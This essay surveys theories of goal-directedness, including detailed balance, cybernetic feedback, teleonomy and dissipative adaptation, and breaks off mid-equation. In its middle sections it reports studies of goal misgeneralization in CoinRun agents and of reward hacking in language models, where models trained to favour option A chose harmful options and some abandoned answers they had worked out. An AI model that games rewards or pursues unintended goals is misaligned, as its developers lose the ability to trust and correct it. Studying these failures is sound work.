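In biology, researchers treat broken detailed balance as a sign that a system is worth studying. Battle, Broedersz and colleagues (2016), in *Broken detailed balance at mesoscopic scales in active biological systems*, note that systems at equilibrium obey detailed balance, whereas living ones have directed flows through their chemical states. They developed a way to look for such flows at larger scales. NWO-I's *Researchers find that the equilibrium of living cells is unsteady* (2016), a news item from a Dutch research funder, reports one of their results, that hair-like protrusions on kidney cells seem to move at random but actually move in cycles.

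Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues (2020), in *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, applied the idea to brain scans of 590 healthy adults. They grouped patterns of activity into eight states and compared how often the brain made each transition between states with how often it made the reverse. At rest the two rates were nearly equal. During a gambling task the net flows between states were almost ten times as strong and formed a loop. Entropy production, their overall measure of the imbalance, was 20 times as high when people made instructed movements as when they rested. It was also twice as high in a hard memory task as in an easy one, although people gave the same number of physical responses in both. The flows vanished when the researchers shuffled the order of the scans.

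Animal behaviour shows why direction in time might matter. A courting male fruit fly turns towards the female, taps her, extends a wing and then sings. In *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) point out that a film of such behaviour ought to look strange played backwards. They use detailed balance as a null hypothesis because it is the least sequence-like way an animal could behave. In a model fitted to recordings of mice, behaviour departed from detailed balance in all five states they examined, and about twice as much during social engagement as in the others.

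An agent with a goal can easily break detailed balance. Someone who regularly walks from home to the shop and returns through the park goes round a loop in one direction. No potential satisfies the equation for that loop, even though the person has a goal, buying milk. Detailed balance is therefore not necessary for having a goal, and it is not sufficient either, because the gas satisfies it without having one. The absence of detailed balance is no better as a criterion, since a waterwheel has no goal and also goes round in one direction.

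The biological results are compatible with those for language models, because whether a system obeys detailed balance depends on which states are tracked. Lynn and colleagues note that a system driven at the molecular level can regain detailed balance when its states are grouped more coarsely. The choice of states matters even more for language models. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) considers text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reversing "This is a book" gives "book a is This", which a model trained on ordinary English would almost never write, so irreversibility at this level mostly reflects the broken grammar of reversed text. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a whole answer as one step, but that also hides any reasoning that led to the answer.

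Groups of models may behave differently. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places language models on a grid, where each chooses between two labels based on its neighbours' choices. The paper argues that nothing guarantees detailed balance here, and reports indirect signs of persistent circulation. The word-game result concerns one model at a time, so these findings don't refute it, but they make it risky to assume that teams of agents show the same tendency.

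### Training a potential into a model

Song and colleagues left open how training shapes the potential. Two of them returned to this a year later: Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, trained models on rewards they had chosen themselves, so they could compare the fitted potential with what training had rewarded. Their method was a common form of reinforcement learning that raises reward but penalizes departures from the model's original probabilities, Q(f→g). If training works perfectly and the reward u depends only on the state reached, the new probabilities are

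T(f→g) = Q(f→g)·exp(u(g)/τ) / Z(f)

where τ is the strength of the penalty and Z(f) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing this by the same formula for the reverse step gives

ln [T(f→g) / T(g→f)] = ln [Q(f→g) / Q(g→f)] + V(f) − V(g)

with V(f) = −u(f)/τ − ln Z(f). As the effective penalty weakens over successive rounds of training, V grows and the first term matters less and less, so the chain approaches detailed balance. A tendency towards detailed balance is thus what one would expect from this kind of training, whether or not the network represents a goal.

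Song and Zhu trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next item in a sequence. The items were eight safety tests for an office assistant in one task and twelve steps in checking a physics problem in the other. Song and Zhu left the rewards out of the prompts and didn't use them to fit the potential. After eight rounds, the fitted potential correlated with the one predicted from the rewards at 0.86 for the safety tests and 0.61 for the physics steps. Training on the safety tests also improved the potential's fit when they reworded the safety-test prompt or moved it to a related setting, but had almost no effect on the physics task.

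This is the best evidence so far that a fitted potential can recover something about a network's training, but the potential does not single out the safety test that training rewarded most. One test earned the top reward of 1, and two others earned 0.75. The agent could not choose the same test twice in a row, so a perfectly trained agent would alternate between the top test and either of the other two. In the limit of long training, the predicted potential of a test f is −u(f), where u(f) is the test's reward, minus the best reward available at the next step. This is −1 − 0.75 for the top test and −0.75 − 1 for the other two, so all three have the same potential of −1.75.

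Song and Zhu then added a reward for moving one way round the eight safety tests and a penalty for moving the other way. Training still raised the average reward. But as the new reward came to outweigh the old one, the correlation r after eight rounds fell from 0.78 to 0.46, meaning that a potential described the model's behaviour less well.

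## A homing torpedo and a cooling cup of tea: teleonomy

A fitted potential cannot represent a goal that an agent keeps missing. An older theory is based instead on how a system responds to its errors. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) offered a single account of purpose for machines and animals, with a homing torpedo as an example. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

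### Steering by error

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. They admit this is vague and make it more precise with negative feedback, where the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next, in a way that tends to close it. The torpedo counts as purposeful because sound from the ship keeps changing how it steers, whereas a clock does not, because its hands are not heading for any particular final position.

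Suppose that the torpedo compares the sound on its left and right, and turns at a rate proportional to the angle θ between its nose and the ship:

θ′ = −g·θ

If it starts 60 degrees off course and g is 0.35 per second, the error halves about every 2 seconds, to 30 degrees and then 15. Now put a cup of tea at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C. The difference D between the two temperatures shrinks roughly as

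D′ = −k·D

With k at 0.035 per minute, the temperature difference between the tea and the room halves about every 20 minutes, so the tea cools to 50 °C and then to 35 °C. The equations for the torpedo and the tea are the same except for the letters used.

The tea fits the 1943 definition uncomfortably well. It gives off its own stored heat, it ends in a definite relation to the room (the same temperature), and the temperature difference between them controls how fast it cools. One could object that the room sends the tea no signal, but Rosenblueth and Wiener did not strictly require one. Tugby (2024) notes in *Teleology* that they counted a magnetic compass as goal-directed in a later paper.

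The torpedo can fail in a way the tea can't, though, because its microphones and rudder take time to work. The tea has no separate sensor or steering gear. If the torpedo steers by an angle that is d seconds out of date, the equation becomes θ′(t) = −g·θ(t − d), and its swings grow instead of shrinking once g·d exceeds π/2. In this example, that happens when the delay exceeds about 4.5 seconds. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that overshoots further each time until it misses its target, and they compare it with patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouth.

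The philosopher Ernest Nagel included this difference in his definition of a goal-directed system, which has three conditions. Two are persistence and plasticity, which Levin and Resnik also use. The third is that the system's parts must be independent, meaning that no law of nature ties the state of one to the state of another. If the torpedo's microphones are disconnected from its rudder, the rudder can be at any angle wherever the ship is. The tea has no such connection to cut, because the laws of heat fix how fast a given cup cools at a given temperature difference. The same condition is meant to exclude the ball in the bowl. Tugby mentions the alternative of accepting that the ball is goal-directed, but much less so than a homing missile.

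Nagel's condition does little to distinguish between neural networks. Some choice of weights could connect almost any input to almost any output, so even a network with random weights has the required independence, and any further distinction has to come from persistence and plasticity. Feedback is a property of the running agent. A language model that answers a question with a single letter is like the snake in the 1943 paper, which strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. The model fixing a bug is more like the torpedo, since each failed test changes what it does next.

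### A ship that isn't there

A torpedo can't get feedback from a ship that has already sunk. Critics of the feedback theory raised this problem of missing targets as early as 1950. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the example of a salmon that still seems to be trying to reach its home stream after the stream has dried up.

A system's goal is also harder to identify if the system never reaches it. Tugby's example is a baby whose parents sleep through its crying at night. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and we can't tell which from the crying alone.

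The obvious remedy is to ask what the system would have done in other circumstances. On this view, a dog that paws at the door of a cave has the goal of getting out if it would leave when the door opened. But if it is freezing outside, the dog might put its nose out, feel the cold and stay, even though it wanted to leave a moment before. We could add "provided that its goal doesn't change", but then we would be using the idea of a goal to define a goal. This is a serious objection to the definition, but it matters less to an experimenter, who can repeat the test on a warm day.

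Another remedy is to look for a representation of the goal inside the system. On this view, the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, even if the heating is broken and the room never reaches it. Many people would deny that a thermostat literally represents anything. Okasha nevertheless thinks that the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common is an inner representation that helps to cause the behaviour. The alternative Okasha offers is that they have nothing in common except that they remind us of people pursuing goals.

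### Pittendrigh's word and Mayr's programme

Biologists were wary of goals for a different reason. For a while they would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them, because that might suggest that the eggs caused the journey. Colin Pittendrigh thought this worry was unfounded, since one can describe behaviour as directed to an end without claiming that the end causes it. In 1958 he coined the word "teleonomic" for such behaviour, to distinguish it from Aristotle's teleology.

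Jacques Monod, in *Chance and Necessity* (1970), made teleonomy part of the definition of life. In his view, living things share one basic project, reproducing their own kind unchanged, and whatever contributes to it is teleonomic. The play of young mammals counts because it helps them develop and holds the group together. But because all organisms share this project, we can't use it to determine whether *E. coli* is after food or a chemical signal. It is even less useful for a language model, which does not ordinarily do anything to reproduce itself.

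Ernst Mayr wanted a narrower term. Writers had used "teleological" for five quite different things, Mayr argued, and confusion was inevitable until they separated them:

| Mayr's category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Teleomatic process | Reaching an end state through physical law alone | A falling stone |
| Teleonomic process | Following a programme to an end point | A salmon's return to its home stream |
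| Purposive behaviour | Acting on a mental representation of a goal | Lionesses that split up to cut off their prey's escape |
| Adapted feature | A structure that natural selection has produced | A heart |
| Cosmic teleology | A tendency of all nature towards perfection | None, in Mayr's view |

In an interview with Web of Stories, Mayr also gives the example of a red-hot piece of iron that cools to room temperature. Like the iron, the cup of tea has an end point but no programme that takes it there. Evolution has no programme either, so Mayr denies that it has a purpose, even though it produces animals that do.

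Mayr's programmes are mainly instructions in DNA, although learning can modify some of them. The instructions exist before the salmon sets out, so nothing in the future has to cause it to swim upstream. They can also specify a stream that no longer exists, which solves the problem of the missing target. Mayr accepts that negative feedback often helps a salmon stay on course, but he thinks feedback improves precision and isn't what makes behaviour goal-directed.

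Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed too, and nobody thinks that a knee has a goal when a doctor taps it. Nagel also complained that we judge behaviour to be goal-directed without ever seeing a programme. Okasha rightly replies that how we recognise something is a different matter from what it is. Okasha's own objection is that DNA is not much like a programme, because which genes are active depends so heavily on their surroundings. (Other writers keep Mayr's distinctions but base them on how far ahead a system plans.)

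A network's weights fit the description better than DNA does, since they stay the same whatever input the network receives. But every network has weights, even an untrained one, so having a programme in this sense excludes no network. Mayr requires the programme to have evolved, and training could take the place of evolution. Unlike evolution, however, training runs on a programme, which computes a reward and adjusts the weights to raise it, so training itself may be teleonomic by Mayr's standard.

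### What selection favours, and what steers

Philosophers have developed the idea of selection into a theory of functions. On the selected-effects view, a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so the theory leaves room for failure. (Other theories do without this history and ask how a part helps to maintain the system it belongs to.)

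Reinforcement learning resembles selection closely enough for the theory to apply, because it makes actions that earn more reward than expected more probable and other actions less probable. The function of the network's behaviour would then be to obtain whatever earned the reward. If a thing's goal were the same as its function, developers could find out a network's goal simply by reading the reward function they wrote.

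The biologist Daniel McShea thinks that selection explains where a bacterium's machinery came from but does not steer the bacterium while it swims. In an online essay, also called *Teleology*, McShea proposes that goal-directed things move inside a larger field that directs them. Sound from the ship surrounds the torpedo, so wherever the torpedo starts and however far it strays, the sound can bring it back. McShea speculates that human wants work similarly. Wanting to go to the post office would be a large, slow-changing brain state that directs the smaller events of thought and movement within it.

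An experimenter can change the field that this theory describes. If the ship is silenced, the torpedo loses its way. But the torpedo's path also depends on how it is built. In the same field, a deaf torpedo would wander, and one with its rudder wired backwards would turn away from the ship. For the language model fixing a bug, the nearest thing to a field is its instructions and the test results, which are there to guide it whichever file it opens. Two networks can use the same instructions and results for different ends, so one still has to find out how the network responds.

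### The coin at the end of the level

The claim that reward reveals a network's goal failed in a simple video game. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it from the screen image. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. A program generated the levels, so the agents could not rely on memorizing a few of them, but it always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

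After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that in new conditions the agent keeps its abilities but pursues something other than what training rewarded.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and tested it on 50,000 new ones. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy of always moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

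The agent's goal could have been the end wall, since the coin had always been next to it. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

The training method produces a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest scores when the agent was at the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no clear difference. Someone looking for a representation of the goal inside the network might have picked the critic and concluded that the goal was the wall. But the critic only helps to train the part that chooses the moves, so it fails Okasha's condition that the representation must help to cause the behaviour.

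"Move right" doesn't fit the older theories of goals well because it has no final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues refused to call a clock purposeful for the same reason, and Mayr also requires an end point. This looks more like a fault in their definitions than a reason to deny that the agent has a goal, since a person can persistently try to walk as far west as possible.

To test whether an agent has a goal or only a habit, Langosco and colleagues used a small grid world, where they could calculate how probable a path is if the system is heading for some square and how probable it is if the system follows an arbitrary rule for each square. One path, which led to where the goal used to be, was about 8 million times as probable if the system had a goal. An arbitrary rule better explained another path, from a policy that got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly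 becomes impractical in larger worlds, and they did not attempt it for CoinRun.

When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents became much better at going for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, reports a similar effect in an agent that trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level and then coped with coins anywhere. Throughout these experiments, the agent got a reward only for the coin. Since the same reward function can produce an agent that runs past the coin and one that seeks it, we can't infer an agent's goal from its reward function alone.

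We also have to know what the agent experienced, and even that can leave the goal uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues gave their own algorithm some images from the new levels, without any reward information, and it produced two candidates for what training had rewarded, in effect the coin and the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at a picture of each. After further training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

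### More rewards, and language models

Developers train current language models in several stages with different rewards, so it would be useful to know whether the latest reward overrides the earlier ones. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents in mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach a single kind of object, such as a red cross. The other 96 had a second stage of training that rewarded them for reaching an object, usually a different one. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

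The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and in about 90% of the pairs they had not used to set the scores, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often. The scores reflected more than the last reward, because agents kept favouring shapes and colours from the first stage even when these played no part in the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learnt less about whatever was new. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the result considerably.

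In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A reward for reaching a yellow line does not specify whether colour or shape should count when the agent must choose between them. The design of the network and the look of the objects probably determine which one it follows. Brown and Young predict the agents' preferences quite well, but they do so by simulating the whole sequence of training and estimating how readily agents learn each feature.

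Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar experiment with language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics word problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for correct answers. They trained one version of each model on questions whose correct answer was always option A, and another on questions with shuffled options. They then tested both versions on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

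Llama 3.1-8B got 82% of the problems right after training on shuffled options. After training in which A was always correct, it got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly continued to solve the problems after the same training. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the Llama model was larger than some of the models that still solved them. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about today's leading models, which are far bigger.

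Some models still worked out the right number but then chose A. An automatic check found this in 19% of answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, while another language model, acting as judge, found it in 66%. The two figures are too far apart to establish how common the behaviour was, but both were far higher than the figures after training on shuffled options.

Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a choice between honest work and something harmful. The most susceptible model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A, and never when the same text was option B. The model had evidently learned to favor option A rather than harm. It is doubtful that the model had acquired a goal at all, because choosing A takes one letter, with no obstacles to overcome or alternative routes to find. The experiment is good evidence that reward does not determine what a model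 learns, but weaker evidence than CoinRun that a model can competently pursue the wrong goal.

### Plankton under a lamp

A defender of selected effects can accept all these results, because a function need not be the system's current goal. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial light suggest that their goal is to keep the brightness around them constant, but Wright thought the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that function and goal can differ in this way. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about people, who tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

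Likewise, in CoinRun, the function of the agent's running is to get the coin, but the agent's aim is to go right. Moving the coin separates two things that had always gone together for the agent, as a lamp does for the plankton.

The reply works, but it gives up selected effects as a test for goals. It is not even certain that the function is to get the coin. Okasha points out that when a behaviour brings a benefit through an intermediate result, selection has favoured that result too, and which one we call the function is partly a convention. During training, running right led to the coin and the coin led to reward, so training favoured running right as well. Admittedly, the code would have rewarded the coin wherever it was, and this gives the developers a clear standard for saying that an agent that runs past the coin has gone wrong. But the agent learnt only from the levels it played,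 so the standard did not help predict that it would run past.

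## A chemical mixture under a driving force: dissipative adaptation

Natural selection works only on things that reproduce, so it can't explain why matter might have looked purposeful before anything could copy itself. The physicist Jeremy England has suggested that a supply of energy could have a similar effect. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) consider a large collection of particles driven by a patterned outside force. They argue that the particles tend towards arrangements that formed by absorbing an unusually large amount of energy from the force and reliably giving it off as heat. England calls this dissipative adaptation. Such arrangements would look designed for that particular force. Some writers go further and treat dissipating energy as the original goal from which all others come.

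### Heat, work and reversed paths

A dish of reacting chemicals sits in a large water bath at a steady temperature. Heat passes between the dish and the bath through random collisions of molecules. If someone also shakes the dish in a regular rhythm, the shaking does work on the mixture, meaning it transfers energy through an organized push. Physicists call such a force a drive. The mixture dissipates energy that enters as work and leaves as heat.

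Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit what we can observe of it. A heat bath at temperature T gains entropy Q/T when it absorbs heat Q. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of everything involved almost never falls.

In 1999 Gavin Crooks published an exact relation for individual paths, where a path is the full sequence of positions and velocities of all the particles. Its reversal starts where the path ended, with every velocity reversed and the drive running backwards. Given their starting points, the two probabilities obey

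P(path) / P(reversal) = exp(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat that the path releases into the bath and k is Boltzmann's constant. The quantity kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A path that releases no heat is exactly as probable as its reversal, and one that releases 10 kT is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable. When the ball in the bowl loses one joule to friction, the exponent is about 2.4 × 10²⁰. That is why nobody sees a resting ball gather heat from the bowl and climb to the rim. Unlike detailed balance, the relation still holds while a drive is acting, as Marsh points out in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022).

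### Comparing two outcomes

Suppose that the mixture starts in state A and could end in state B or state C. Let R be the probability of the reversal in each case. Crooks's relation gives P(A→B) = R(B)·exp(Q(B)/kT), and the same for C. Dividing one by the other gives

P(A→B) / P(A→C) = [R(B)/R(C)] · exp((Q(B) − Q(C))/kT)

This applies to single, exactly specified paths. An outcome that anyone could observe, such as "a crystal has formed", covers a vast number of arrangements, and the paths to them release different amounts of heat. Perunov and colleagues average over the paths and, after some approximations, reach

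ln [P(A→B) / P(A→C)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ means the value for B minus the value for C. Ω is, roughly, the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome, so disordered outcomes have an advantage. R is again the reversal probability. It is higher when fewer energy barriers separate the outcome from the start, so this term favours whatever is easy to reach. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, in units of kT.

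Φ corrects for how much that heat varies between paths. If half the paths to an outcome release 5 kT and half absorb 5 kT, the average is zero but Φ is 4.3. Other things being equal, this outcome is about 74 times less likely than one whose paths neither release nor absorb heat. An outcome is therefore more likely if its paths reliably release a lot of heat than if they only do so on average.

Perunov and colleagues illustrate the heat term with a particle in the middle of three equally deep wells, separated by barriers of, say, 10 kT. Random jolts occasionally carry the particle over the left or right barrier, equally often. A drive then makes the left well and the barrier beside it rise and fall together, by 5 kT each way. The climb out of the left well stays at 10 kT, the same as from the right well, but the climb into it varies between 5 and 15 kT. Most jumps to the left happen when that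 climb is near 5 kT, and at that moment they are e⁵, or 148, times as likely as jumps to the right. The left well is also at its lowest then, so a jump into it releases 5 kT of heat while a jump to the right releases none, a difference that exactly matches the factor of e⁵.

Over a whole cycle, jumps to the left are about 27 times as frequent as jumps to the right, and the particle spends 27 times as long in the left well as in the right one. It absorbs no net energy while it stays there, because the rise and fall of the well cancel out, so the heat came from its move into the left well.

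In a real mixture, resonance could play the role of the moving well. A child on a swing gains the most energy from pushes that match the swing's rhythm, and some arrangements of molecules likewise absorb more energy from a given drive than others do. An arrangement that resonates with the drive can gain enough energy to cross a barrier that random jolts would rarely get it over. Once it has given off that energy as heat, it is unlikely to cross back.

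### A deeper hole is no easier to fall into

Crooks's relation compares the probability of a path with that of its reversal. By itself, it does not show how likely that path is compared with other paths, so it does not establish a law that matter tends to dissipate. Brown and Sivak (2019), in *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines*, summarize England's work roughly as such a law, in which systems are more likely to follow paths with higher dissipation.

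A ball on a ridge between two holes, one twice as deep as the other, is equally likely to roll either way, although rolling into the deeper hole releases twice as much heat. This is consistent with Crooks's relation because the extra heat makes the ball correspondingly less likely to climb back out. In the equation, the rise in Ψ and the fall in R cancel. In other cases, the fall in R can easily outweigh the rise in Ψ. If outcome B releases 10 kT more heat than C but its reversal is a million times less probable, C is about 45 times as likely as B.

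Perunov and colleagues would reply that the number of possible outcomes is enormous, and that among those with the same Ω and R, the likely ones must have a high Ψ − Φ. This is correct, but finding the outcomes with equal R requires knowing the rate of every possible transition. They admit that with such knowledge "we may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". The averages are also hard to work with, because extremely rare paths that release little heat can dominate them. They deal with this by counting only the likely paths, and they describe their last step as heuristic. The equation is useful for listing the influences on a driven system, but it will rarely predict an outcome that someone hasn't already worked out by other means.

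### Resonance and broken glass

Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, tested the idea on a simulated toy chemistry. Particles drifted at random and reacted with one another while a periodic force acted on them. The mixture came to resonate at the frequency of the force, and Kachman and colleagues found that the extra work absorbed by the resonant structures was key to stabilizing them. Perunov and colleagues had already mentioned early results of this kind, in which changing the frequency of the force shifted the resonance peak. They had also cited an experiment in which silver nanorods assembled under coloured light and came to resonate at its frequency.

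But Kachman and colleagues also describe a case in which the mixture absorbed a great deal of work, changed irreversibly, and reached states that were, in words Marsh quotes, "less capable of absorbing work than their predecessors".

This contradicts the popular version of the theory but not the theory itself, which concerns how much energy a system absorbed on its way to a state. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) gave the popular version, describing groups of atoms that restructure themselves to burn more and more energy. England had warned against this reading two years earlier, in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*. In his example, a loud note at the right pitch makes a goblet vibrate strongly, but the most likely result may be "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", and the shards no longer respond to the note.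 He added that a system close to equilibrium settles into the state where it produces the least entropy, after producing extra entropy on the way there.

*Drive-specific adaptation in disordered mechanical networks of bistable springs* (2019) later found a similar effect in simulated disordered networks of springs, each with two possible resting lengths. For a certain range of forces, the networks settled into shapes that absorbed little energy from the particular force acting on them.

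Werlang, Matos and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems*, found both results in systems with only three energy levels. In one system, light lifts the system from level a to a high level e, from which it can fall either back to a or into a third level, b. The light has no effect on a system in b, so the system absorbs energy until it happens to land there, and almost none afterwards. With the levels arranged differently, the system keeps falling back to a level from which the light can lift it again, and absorption stays high. A system with four levels can do either, depending on which jump the light drives. Werlang and colleagues call these behaviours "energy-avoiding" and "energy-seeking", but the goals are as-if goals, because the arrangement of the levels and the colour of the light fully explain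 what happens.

England has been careful about what the work implies for biology. Early coverage in Scientific American included the claim that life should be "as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". One of the 2017 simulations involved a soup of 25 chemicals. The World Economic Forum's *This new theory for how life was created goes against everything* (2017) reported that what the simulations meant for the origin of life remained unclear. England told Live Science, in *Was the Origin of Life a Fluke?*, that the work did not yet show how hard it is to make something as complex as a bacterium.

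### Robots that settle into a dance

England and others later developed a more practical principle. It starts from particles in a fluid that is warmer at one end. The particles jiggle more at the warm end and collect at the cold end, because they are slower to leave places where they move less. In the simplest case, their density is proportional to 1/D, where D measures how fast they spread, so a region with a quarter of the D has four times the density.

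Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021), in *Low rattling*, applied this to small robots. Each has three links about 5 centimetres long, joined by two motorized hinges. A robot can't travel on its own because its outer links, or arms, don't touch the ground, but several robots inside a ring push one another about. The drive is the programmed pattern of arm movements, and a configuration q is the position and angle of every robot.

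To predict where the robots will spend their time, one watches several short stretches of motion from each configuration. The covariance matrix C(q) records how widely the resulting displacements vary, and in which directions. Chvykov and colleagues define the rattling of q as

R(q) = ½ ln det C(q)

Rattling occurs when matter turns incoming energy into random motion, as England explains in a news item from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers. Let R(q) be the amount of rattling in configuration q (a different R from the reversal probability). The predicted long-run probability of finding the robots in q is proportional to exp(−γ·R(q)), with γ a constant of about 1, so the robots should collect in configurations where the drive produces little rattling.

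Three robots spent over 99% of their time in about 0.1% of the possible configurations, where they moved together in regular patterns that Chvykov and colleagues call dances. Changing the pattern of the robots' arm movements changed the dances. When the researchers switched at random between two patterns of arm movements, only the configurations common to both remained, as the theory had predicted. Adding random arm movements made the order disappear.

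This is a better result than the toy chemistry because the theory made predictions from short observations, and those predictions held up when tested. Chvykov and colleagues say that the theory assumes motion so complicated that it is close to random, and that one can construct exceptions. They add that it can also break down when differences in energy matter as much as differences in rattling. Energy differences mattered less in the robot experiments because the robots moved on a level surface.

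The dances are attractors, and each one suits its drive so well that it looks intended. But when a chance collision breaks up a dance, the robots knock into each other until they fall into a dance again, which may be a different one. A dance lasts because little disturbs it, and the robots have nothing like the bacterium's comparison of present and past concentrations.

### Entropy as a purpose

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark traces goals back to physics, starting from Fermat's principle and then treating dissipation, the increase of entropy, as a goal built into thermodynamics. In his account, living things help to dissipate energy faster, and natural selection gradually replaces the goal of dissipation with that of replication. This may be partly true as a history of how goal-directed things arose. Self-copying does release heat, and Perunov and colleagues think that copying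 is an especially good way for matter to keep absorbing energy without losing the structure that absorbs it. But a cause of a goal need not itself be a goal, just as the CoinRun agent was rewarded for the coin in training but ran past it.

Effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of faster technological growth, goes further. Its founder, writing as Beff Jezos, cited Perunov and colleagues and said that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilizations. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but rejects this use of it. The derivation assumes that something outside the system does work on it, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on the universe. The essay adds that if people can choose whether to follow the supposed tendency, it can't be much like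 a law of physics, since nobody can choose whether to obey gravity.

The essay also shows that entropy production is a poor way to tell living things from everything else. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but so would the dark soil if the tree weren't there. Mercury has no life, but it absorbs roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth because its closeness to the Sun makes up for its much smaller size.

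A later example from the discussion on LessWrong uses black holes, whose entropy is proportional to the square of their mass. Two black holes of 3 solar masses have 9 + 9 = 18 units of entropy between them. If they merge into one of 6 solar masses, it has 36, or slightly less because gravitational waves carry off some of the mass. A civilization that used all the light of the Milky Way, about 10³⁷ watts, and released it as heat at the temperature of empty space would take roughly 100 billion years or more to create as much entropy as the merger. If this civilization prevented the merger to protect an inhabited planet nearby, it would have done terribly by the standard of entropy, so anyone who thinks it did well is using some other standard.

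If dissipation were only a local goal, which matter pursues as far as the barriers around it allow, no result would count as failure. A mixture that settles into a state of low absorption has done what the barriers allowed, and so has one that keeps absorbing. The same problem arose with the thrown ball and physical action.

### The heat from a chip

A computer chip is also a driven system. Electrical work goes in and heat comes out, so Crooks's relation applies to it. A chip that draws 500 watts and takes a hundredth of a second to produce one token releases about 10²¹ kT as heat, which makes the reverse process extremely improbable. The same is true if the network has random weights and produces gibberish.

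The simplest kind of network uses every weight each time it runs. A trained network and an untrained one of the same size therefore perform the same number of operations and should release similar amounts of heat. The amounts may differ, because a circuit uses more energy when more of its bits switch between 0 and 1. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (2024), found that changing the numbers in a matrix multiplication, without changing its size, could alter a chip's power use by almost 40%. It might therefore be possible to tell trained weights from random ones with a sensitive power meter.

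The chip's heat still couldn't reveal a goal. If one swaps the "left" and "right" labels on the outputs of the network that plays CoinRun, the chip performs the same calculation and releases the same heat for any given screen image, but the agent runs the other way. If one instead reorders the nodes within a layer, along with their connections, the agent behaves as before, but the heat may change because numbers pass through the circuits in a different order. Over a whole task, the heat mostly reflects how long the agent keeps working. A model that repairs a program quickly uses less energy than one that runs for an hour and fails.

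Brown and Sivak explain Landauer's principle, which sets a lower limit on the heat from computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT·ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, whatever the bit represented. Present chips are far above this limit. If the 500-watt chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, each operation uses more than 100 million times the minimum for a single bit.

Brown and Sivak also describe a more interesting link between heat and information. When a system's surroundings change, the work it wastes on average is

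W/kT = I(memory) − I(prediction)

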